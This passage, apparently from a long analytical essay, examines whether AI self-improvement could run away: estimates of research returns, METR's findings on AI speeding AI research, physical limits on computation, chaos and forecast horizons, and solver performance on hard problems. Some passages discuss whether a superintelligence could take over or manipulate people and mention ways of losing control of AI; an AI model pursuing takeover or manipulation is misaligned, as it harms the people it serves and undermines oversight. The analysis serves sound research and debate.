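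The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over the work of designing them. The AI researchers run twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into 4 years. But if each doubling takes at least three months, the pace levels off at four doublings a year and computer speed stays finite.

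Ord proves that growth can reach infinity at a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. With any fixed minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a particular date. Such a minimum matters in practice because training runs can now take three months or more, although companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Even one doubling every three months would make computers 16 times faster each year. Ord expects some limit to stop the growth eventually, but notes that this might happen only many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

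### Estimates of the returns parameter

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues report, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes slowing growth. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, close to the last row of the table. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

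There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ at or below 1. A likely explanation is that companies were also buying far more computing power at the time, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the computers. If so, the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

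Experiments need computing power too, and twenty million AI researchers would have to share it. In another 2025 paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that the available data were consistent with two possibilities. Better software alone can't produce an explosion if the experiments needed to make progress grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

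It is also unclear what A should measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models for measuring research in units of efficiency, which hides the difference between running more AI researchers and having better ones. A company could keep doubling its efficiency and end up with a billion mediocre AI researchers who never have the idea that a single brilliant one would. Ord therefore says the standard models describe an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, but he regards them as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its own intelligence.

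Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approach the problem from the other direction and ask how much AI would have to help. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

1. The efficiency of AI training methods has roughly tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so the return to research effort is about 1.
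2. Making training 2.7 times more efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
3. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, those 6.5 points multiply research effort by roughly 2.7 as well. That effort then produces another improvement of the same size, and the process can sustain itself.

So the threshold is a productivity gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its models made them four times as productive, over a period when the company's best score rose by 16 points. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, even using the fourfold figure, which was probably too high. But they expected the gain per point to be rising, and the threshold would drop to about 10% if the return to research effort were 1.5 instead of 1.

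### AI's record in AI research

More recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research with unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the results, gives the central estimate that AI abilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

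A twofold speed-up doesn't establish that r is above 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation is probably closer than it seemed, but draws a weaker conclusion about what would happen afterwards. The speed-up rules out the view that extra research labour is useless without extra computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still begin to slow research later, or many new methods may work only in ever larger training runs.

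METR also measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Chan and colleagues report that horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months, and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest update added tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

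This is very rapid progress on the kind of work that AI research involves. But it doesn't measure r, because companies were adding staff and computing power throughout the period. A model with twice the horizon of its predecessor also isn't necessarily as productive as two copies of that predecessor.

Results are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

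AI systems also perform unevenly on AI research. Chan and colleagues mention an AI safety research problem for which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions than human experts. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier models, which generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solved few complex debugging problems.

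Cunningham and colleagues show that such an imbalance could cause a temporary spurt in progress. If training a model requires two kinds of computation and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. If each kind starts at half the total cost, making the first ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45%, while making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by just under 50%.

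### Why a complexity class can't supply the number

Naam takes an exponent from chemistry and uses it to predict how fast minds could improve. In chemistry, N is the size of a molecule, and the running time of a particular method grows as N². Designing a mind has no comparable measure of problem size, and N² means little until someone chooses a scale for intelligence.

Walsh's warning about the choice of scale applies here, and Ord illustrates it with chess ratings. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, but every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Likewise, if we relabel each of Naam's minds with the square of its old intelligence level, the work of designing one goes from quadratic to linear in its intelligence, though the minds are unchanged. The course of self-improvement depends on how the work needed for the next improvement compares with the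 research ability it adds, whatever scale we use. A complexity class doesn't measure how much research ability an improvement adds.

We also can't work out β from the hardness of the problems that researchers face. Finding the best layout for a chip's components is NP-hard, but engineers used good layouts and a growing number of people to double the density of chips about every two years for decades. We couldn't have used complexity theory to predict that the doublings would continue for so long, or how many more people they would take.

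Companies could collect much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI developers spend on running models to do research, and almost none on how much research effort increases when a model gets better. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would move with twice as much of each. Companies would need to repeat these measurements regularly, because r can change as researchers use up the easy ideas or find new ones. Physical limits will eventually push r below 1, but Chan and colleagues are uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

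## Limits from physics and from unpredictability

The laws of physics restrict every machine, whatever method it uses. A machine with a given amount of energy or matter can perform only so many operations. Some systems also amplify tiny errors so quickly that nobody can predict their behavior for long. One of Walsh's six arguments against runaway machine intelligence is that there are fundamental physical limits. Yampolskiy agreed that such limits exist, but thought they might be too far away to matter in practice.

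### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. Suppose that a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states of the cell have become one. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the laws of motion never merge two states of an isolated system, so the lost information must go somewhere else, such as the microscopic motion of molecules. At temperature T, erasing one bit therefore releases heat of at least

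E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt of power can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, which a computer can in principle avoid. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be worked out from its output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possibilities for the inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information, which is called reversible computing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes it as the only way around Landauer's limit. Many gates in today's chips discard information each time they operate.

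### How much more efficient chips could become

A useful operation uses far more energy than erasing one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much more energy-efficient ordinary chips could become in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. A compact circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, so one multiplication takes at least 30 switching events, and perhaps 3,000 once the circuits that control the calculation are included.

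Each switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum to keep random heat from flipping bits too often. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors. Taking this into account, Ho and colleagues put the likely limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so their central estimate leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

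The H100 uses about 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for each 16-bit operation. In principle, energy efficiency could improve by that factor, but chips of the present kind can probably improve only about 200-fold. The energy efficiency of AI chips was doubling about every 2.7 years when Ho and colleagues wrote, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. Reversible chips, or chips that compute with light, might go further, but the 200-fold estimate does not cover them.

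### The most a kilogram could do

Other limits depend on mass. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's formula for the energy in a mass m, E = mc², with the quantum relation between energy and frequency. Bremermann conjectured that no self-contained computer can process more than

mc²/h

bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

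Lloyd notes that physicists have criticised this derivation, partly for misreading Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin leads to a similar figure. They proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most

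4E/h = 4mc²/h

operations per second, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Using more logic gates in parallel doesn't raise the total, because each gate then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to this. The computer would have to use all the energy in its mass for computation, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases. In a real laptop, nearly all of that energy remains in the mass of its particles, and billions of electrons represent a single bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit by three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on how much of the computation runs in parallel. It also considers a more realistic machine, which would store each bit in an atomic nucleus and perform at most 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

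Even these numbers are small compared with the number of steps an exponential search can require. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Earth formed, would have performed about 10⁹² operations. If each operation could test one setting of the variables in a 3-SAT instance, the computer could have tried every setting of about 306 variables. Yet Rintanen's planning program solved an instance with millions of variables in seconds. Bremermann similarly concluded in 1962 that speed alone will not solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, so people should look for better methods.

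### Brains and data centres

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at Landauer's limit. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the computation needed to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second plausible, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith also thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ per second would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. Neuroscientists have reached no consensus on how much computation is needed.

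The largest AI data centre operating in 2026 has about a gigawatt of computing equipment. The table uses a gigawatt of H100 chips as a rough stand-in, although newer chips are more efficient.

| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain (Carlsmith's range) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| One-gigawatt data centre with H100 chips | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| One gigawatt, at the likely limit for ordinary chips | 2.9 × 10²³ |
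| One gigawatt, counting bit erasures at Landauer's limit | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| One kilogram, with bits stored in atomic nuclei | 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram, Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| One kilogram, Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

The rows use different units, since one floating-point operation involves many single-bit steps. Even so, the data centre already performs four to eight orders of magnitude more operations per second than Carlsmith's range for one brain, and nearly 30 orders of magnitude fewer than Lloyd's limit for one kilogram. These physical limits give no reason to expect machines to stop near human ability.

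The brain may still be more efficient than computer chips. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, an H100 chip can match it, but uses 700 watts to the brain's 20. Chips at the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues could perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, which would make them six times as efficient as the brain. If the brain instead performs the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations per second, those chips would be only about one-seventeenth as efficient.

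The limit on ordinary chips is close enough to affect how cheap AI can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity could power at most about 10²² operations, even if the chips were free. That would run a system at 10¹⁵ operations per second for nearly four months. An H100 running at that speed uses a dollar's worth of electricity in about 14 hours. Once chips reached the limit, further growth in computing would need more electricity.

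### Why forecasts run out

More computing power can't always make up for missing information. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecaster measures the starting state with an error ε, and that errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is about

ε × e^(λt).

If the forecast is useful only while the error stays below some tolerance δ, it stops being useful when ε × e^(λt) = δ. Solving for t gives the forecast horizon,

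T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) applies essentially this formula to AI agents. Here 1/λ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Measuring K times more accurately extends the horizon by ln K of these periods. A million-fold improvement adds 13.8 periods, which is about two weeks if errors grow 2.7-fold every day. Another million-fold improvement adds only two more weeks.

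Extra computation helps an exponential search as slowly as it helps a forecast of a chaotic system. Chaos is a firmer limit in two respects. Researchers can speed up a search by finding a better method, but no forecasting method can reduce λ, because λ is a property of the system. The limit from chaos also doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture like P ≠ NP.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can work out its own forecast horizon in every possible environment. As with the halting problem, this rules out a method that always works, but an agent may still estimate its horizon well in the environments it meets. Weather forecasters routinely estimate theirs by running many simulations from slightly different starting points and seeing how soon they diverge.

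### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The table has only three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and a gap L of at least 5 centimetres to the others. A ball bounces between them without friction, and the aim is to keep it there as long as possible.

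Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk. The disk is curved, so the ball hits a part of the surface that faces in a slightly different direction, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle to 2d/R. By the time the ball has travelled the 5 centimetres to the next disk, it is off by at least

L × 2d/R = 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Launching the ball much more precisely wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

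A launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let a player predict the ball's path for about four bounces. Atomic accuracy, which is a million times finer, would add only eight more. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, however good its simulations and machinery.

But some people are far better at real pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up ramps that score points and return it to the flippers. They do well mostly by keeping the ball out of the parts of the table where its motion is unpredictable.

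### Weather and people

The weather is a more important example. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, detailed simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place. For decades, the useful range of forecasts grew by roughly one day per decade, even though forecasters' computers became exponentially faster. The logarithm in the formula for the horizon would produce such steady progress.

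The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict than the formula implies. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, have mainly improved forecasts within that limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February 2025 and reported that it beat the centre's physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which can make a forecast up to 15 days ahead in less than a minute. Such models also need much less computing power than physics-based ones, so forecasters can explore many more possible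 outcomes.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit in 2025. Using GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, they adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until they matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could forecast the future this way, because the adjustments require knowing the weather in advance. It is also doubtful whether AI models can reveal the true limit, since Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow too slowly in a similar model.

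Human headroom is close to zero for forecasts of daily weather well beyond the prediction horizon, because anyone could do about as well as a superintelligence by looking up the average for the date. Heninger and Johnson distinguish this from the low headroom in noughts and crosses, where people already play almost perfectly because the game is easy. They don't claim that most tasks are like either. Long-run averages are often predictable even in a chaotic system, and Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could find patterns there that people have missed.

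They also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict how someone would react in some circumstances. They found evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but it is unclear how much this affects a whole person's behaviour. Persuasion may not need such precise predictions. An advertiser doesn't know which customers will respond to an offer, but can learn which offer works best on average and keep adjusting it.

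### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman extend the comparison with weather to business and politics. They assume that AI will far outperform everyone in many fields, but argue that its advantage will shrink as plans get longer. In their view, the error of any forecast rises with time until the forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb and extra intelligence can't improve it.

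They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An engineer's design can be judged before anyone builds it, unlike a company's ten-year strategy. They also think it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided people. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If long-range strategy gains little from superior intelligence, the all-AI firm will have only a small advantage.

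Long calculation is useful in chess because the rules never change and each player has few legal moves. The only full explanation of why a queen sacrifice wins may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that plans based on such a tree are worth much in a world where surprises soon make most of it irrelevant.

Their argument depends on how much of our uncertainty is unavoidable. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, it succeeds 12% of the time. A planner who could raise the success rate of each step to 99% would succeed 82% of the time. No planner can do that if the failures come from chaos, but if they come from ignorance or carelessness, a better planner has the greatest advantage in long plans.

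Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, we would expect companies to choose leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

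This is good evidence that companies want more from their leaders than high test scores, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the differences between Swedish conscripts are small compared with the gap Barak and Edelman assume. Chief executives of large companies also scored higher than those of small ones (0.85 against 0.4). One reader objected that scientists and engineers need long-term plans too, citing Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman completed.

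Barak and Edelman's second reason for doubt concerns training. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 will get through 1,000 actions and reach a reward, so the system has very few successes to learn from. Developers have still lengthened the tasks that AI can complete, as METR's time horizons show. But METR's tasks take people hours or days and mostly have checkable results, whereas Barak and Edelman had in mind strategies that unfold over years.

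A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* replied that some ways of losing control of AI don't require superior long-range planning.

### Open-ended environments

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from unpredictability. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain adequate mathematical models of brains or of the environments people live in. Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

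They illustrate the alternative with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players is expected to grow by 5% per round. But a typical player gets about as many good tosses as bad ones, and one of each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a 10% loss every two rounds, or about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while the typical player has lost more than 99% of their wealth.

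Machine learning has a related weakness. The usual mathematical guarantees apply when a system meets the same mix of situations in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human world is not ergodic and always produces situations outside that mix, so good results in training guarantee nothing about how the system will perform in use.

They are right that the guarantee disappears, but a system can work well without one, as heuristics for NP-hard problems do. They also write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If so, coping with an open-ended world doesn't require an accurate mathematical model of it.

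They do not attribute this ability to anything non-physical. They argue that nobody could write down the equations for a brain or measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. That is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but much less of one to building a different system with similar or greater abilities. For example, the engineers whose chess computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not need a model of his neurons.

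Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. They dated their paper 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody had found a proof before, so no training data could have included it, and it counts against their prediction. They could reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, not an open-ended environment. The proof doesn't test their claim about human affairs.

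### Acting without a forecast

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that appeals to chaos tend to prove too much. If chaos is common and planning needs prediction, then people shouldn't be able to achieve much either, yet they do. To show that a superintelligence couldn't outdo us, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. The post argues that there is no principled reason to believe this, especially since we expect human science to keep advancing.

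This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes powerful AI impossible. It is less effective against Barak and Edelman, who already assume that people and machines face the same limits. If two planners can do no better than the same rule of thumb, neither has an advantage. Their position depends on how many important decisions are like that, and we can't learn that from chaos theory alone.

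A better reply to them is that success often depends on control rather than prediction. Gwern quotes a saying the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, a double pendulum (one rod hanging from the end of another) can swing chaotically, but rapidly shaking its support can hold it upright without anyone having to predict its swings.

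Control has limits too. Von Neumann was thinking of the weather, and more than 70 years later nobody can control it. A controller must be able to push the system hard enough and in the right places, so a clever adviser who cannot act would gain little from this approach.

A gambler can also control how much is at stake. Nobody can predict the coin in Peters's game, but a player who knows that the process isn't ergodic can turn the game from ruinous to profitable by betting less. A player who risks only a quarter of their wealth each time multiplies it by 1.125 after a good toss and by 0.9 after a bad one. The product is 1.0125, so the typical player now gains about 0.6% per round and is 86% richer after 100 rounds.

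Commenters on LessWrong made similar points about Heninger's work. One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* wrote that control usually means avoiding situations that demand genius. Another, on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a capable AI to produce plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

Finally, an agent can revise its plans. The formula for the forecast horizon assumes that the forecaster measures the system once and then only watches. Suppose instead that an agent measures the system again after every interval s and corrects its course, which brings the error back down to ε. The error then never exceeds

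ε × e^(λs),

however long the plan lasts. If the agent makes a correction once per error-growth time, the error reaches 2.7ε between corrections. If it does so ten times as often, the error reaches only 1.1ε.

Speed is therefore much more useful for correcting a plan than for making a distant forecast. Even if an AI predicted next year's events no better than a human organisation, it could stay closer to its goal by observing and responding many times faster. Fast correction works best for decisions that are easy to change. A company can adjust its prices every day, but it can't recover most of the cost of a factory built in the wrong place.

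## Measured performance on problems that are hard in theory

Theorems and physical laws limit what any solver can do, but they don't show how close existing solvers come to those limits. Measurements can show this, at least for the instances that someone has tried. The travelling salesman problem has one of the longest records of such attempts.

### Very long tours

In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved that they had the shortest round trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip, which a laser had to visit one after another. The number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. Their program, Concorde, avoided checking them individually:

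1. It solved an easier problem, in which a trip may use fractions of a connection between two points. The answer is never longer than the shortest real trip, so its length is a lower bound.
2. It looked for a condition that every real trip meets but this answer breaks, added the condition and solved the problem again. The lower bound usually rose.
3. When new conditions stopped helping, it picked a connection and considered separately the trips that use it and the trips that don't. It dropped any case whose lower bound exceeded the length of the best trip already known.

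In 2006, researchers proved that a tour of 85,900 locations on a computer chip was the shortest possible. Keld Helsgaun had found the tour with a heuristic two years earlier, but the proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many computers. In 2025, William Cook, Helsgaun and colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, using walking times along real streets, and proved it optimal.

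Solvers can handle much larger problems if a tiny error is acceptable. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long. Nobody knows whether a shorter one exists, but a superintelligence could shorten it by at most about 3,600 kilometres.

Much smaller instances can be far harder. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed arrangements of points on a flat map for which the lower bound in the first step is unusually poor. Concorde needed several days to solve an arrangement of 200 points, more than a million times longer than for an ordinary instance of that size.

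### Millions of variables, or a few hundred

The best programs for 3-SAT and related problems in industry use conflict-driven clause learning. The program guesses values one variable at a time and works out which other values each guess forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a new condition that forbids that combination. If an instance has 1,000 variables and the new condition involves ten of them, the condition rules out exactly one combination of values for those ten, which eliminates 2⁹⁹⁰ settings of the full 1,000 at once.

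Rintanen's planning program, which solved a satellite task with almost 20 million variables, can also prove that a plan doesn't exist. Such a proof has to rule out every possible plan, so a lucky guess can't produce it. Gwern quotes the program's result on a task about moving aircraft around an airport. It proved that no plan with 65 time steps would work, in an instance with 1.12 million variables and 108 million conditions, and then found a plan with 85 steps.

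Yet such programs sometimes fail on problems with only a few hundred variables. One example is putting 21 pigeons into 20 holes so that no two share a hole, which takes 420 variables and 4,221 conditions when written as true-or-false conditions. The task is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of step-by-step reasoning these programs rely on needs exponentially many steps to prove it impossible as the number of pigeons grows. The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it covers only that kind of reasoning, and a program that can count solves the problem immediately.

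A reader commenting on a 2024 post on the blog Computational Complexity wrote that SAT solvers struggle badly with some small, easily recognised formulas. The reader said programmers don't bother to fix this because such formulas don't occur in industrial problems.

The difficulty of random instances is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one method. Researchers generate each instance by picking three random variables for each condition and flipping a coin to decide whether each should be true or false. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of conditions to variables. If the ratio is well below 4.27, nearly every large instance has a solution, and programs find one quickly. If it is well above 4.27, almost no instance has a solution, and contradictions appear sooner than they do near 4.27. The hardest instances have ratios near 4.27, where there are few clues about whether a solution exists.

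A simple calculation gives a rough idea of why there is a threshold. Any particular setting satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. With n variables and m conditions, the average number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

For random 3-SAT instances with n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows if m/n is above 5.19. Almost all large instances already have no solution once m/n is above about 4.27, but a few with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average up between those two ratios.

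In 1997 Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and David McAllester challenged their colleagues to prove that a hard random instance with 700 variables has no solution. Olivier Dubois and Gilles Dequen did so in 2001. An instance of that size has about 3,000 conditions, compared with 108 million in the airport task. Random instances that have solutions can be much easier. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method from statistical physics that solves instances with about a million variables at ratios slightly below the threshold.

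### What language models add

Rishi Hazra and colleagues used random 3-SAT in 2024 and 2025 to test whether language models can reason. The models were much less accurate on the hard instances near the threshold, which suggests that they had relied on shortcuts for the easier ones. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, showed more signs of systematic search than the others. GPT-4 did much better when it only had to translate a problem into conditions and an ordinary SAT solver did the search. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the advantage of using a solver is likely to last.

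Some people consider using such tools cheating. Another reader of the 2024 post on Computational Complexity complained that OpenAI's best model couldn't add two 20-digit numbers. Others pointed out that ChatGPT could do so by writing and running a short program, and one asked how that differs from what a person would do. What an AI could accomplish depends on the combination of model and tools.

Language models can also improve SAT solvers. In 2025 a team at Nvidia gave AI agents the code of leading programs from the previous year's international SAT competition. The agents repeatedly changed the code and tested the results. The resulting programs outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's instances. This is direct but narrow evidence that AI can find better heuristics than experts for an NP-complete problem, a possibility Aaronson left open when he wrote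 about robots with better "imperfect heuristics".

### Optiland

Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for a world where people can solve the NP problems that come up in practice, while cryptographic codes remain secure. The idea doesn't fit neatly into complexity theory.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on which conjectures are true. In one of them, Heuristica, P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average. In another, Cryptomania, people can send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a key. We can't live in both, as Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity, because secure codes require problems that are hard on average. Practical problems are apparently neither worst cases nor typical draws from a simple distribution. Researchers who work on SAT programs suggested to Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones people design to be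 hard, but nobody has turned this into a mathematical definition.

In 2022 Fortnow thought the world was heading towards Optiland but was still a long way from an AI that could fill in and check the details of a research paper's proofs. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, repeats that prediction and says Fortnow had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. The post asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. It also predicts that the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis will never beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

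A month later Fortnow was a little more guarded. He wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that AI provides "some of" what P = NP would, and that an efficient method for all NP problems would speed up work such as curing diseases.

One reader of the 2024 post noted that SAT programs often fail in practice, but people tend not to publish the failures. Another suspected that "hard in practice" is partly social, since users learn to avoid formulations that solvers handle badly, and programmers tune their solvers to the problems users bring. The success rate on established industrial problems therefore probably overstates how well the same programs would do on a new kind of problem. An AI could also learn to choose good formulations, but it would need time and practice, as people did.

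### Chess and Go

How hard chess and Go are on an n-by-n board depends on the rules, and two more complexity classes help describe it. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time. The hardest problems in EXPTIME are called EXPTIME-complete, and they provably need exponential time.

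| Game on an n-by-n board | Rule that matters | Deciding who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | No limit on the length of a game | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess | The number of moves is at most a polynomial in n | PSPACE-complete |
| Go | A player may not immediately recapture a single stone in a way that repeats the last position | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go | No earlier position may ever recur | At least as hard as every problem in PSPACE |

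Gwern treats Go as a PSPACE problem, which isn't accurate under every rule set. The ordinary board is fixed at 19 by 19, so a finite table could in principle list the best move in every position. Nobody could build that table, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

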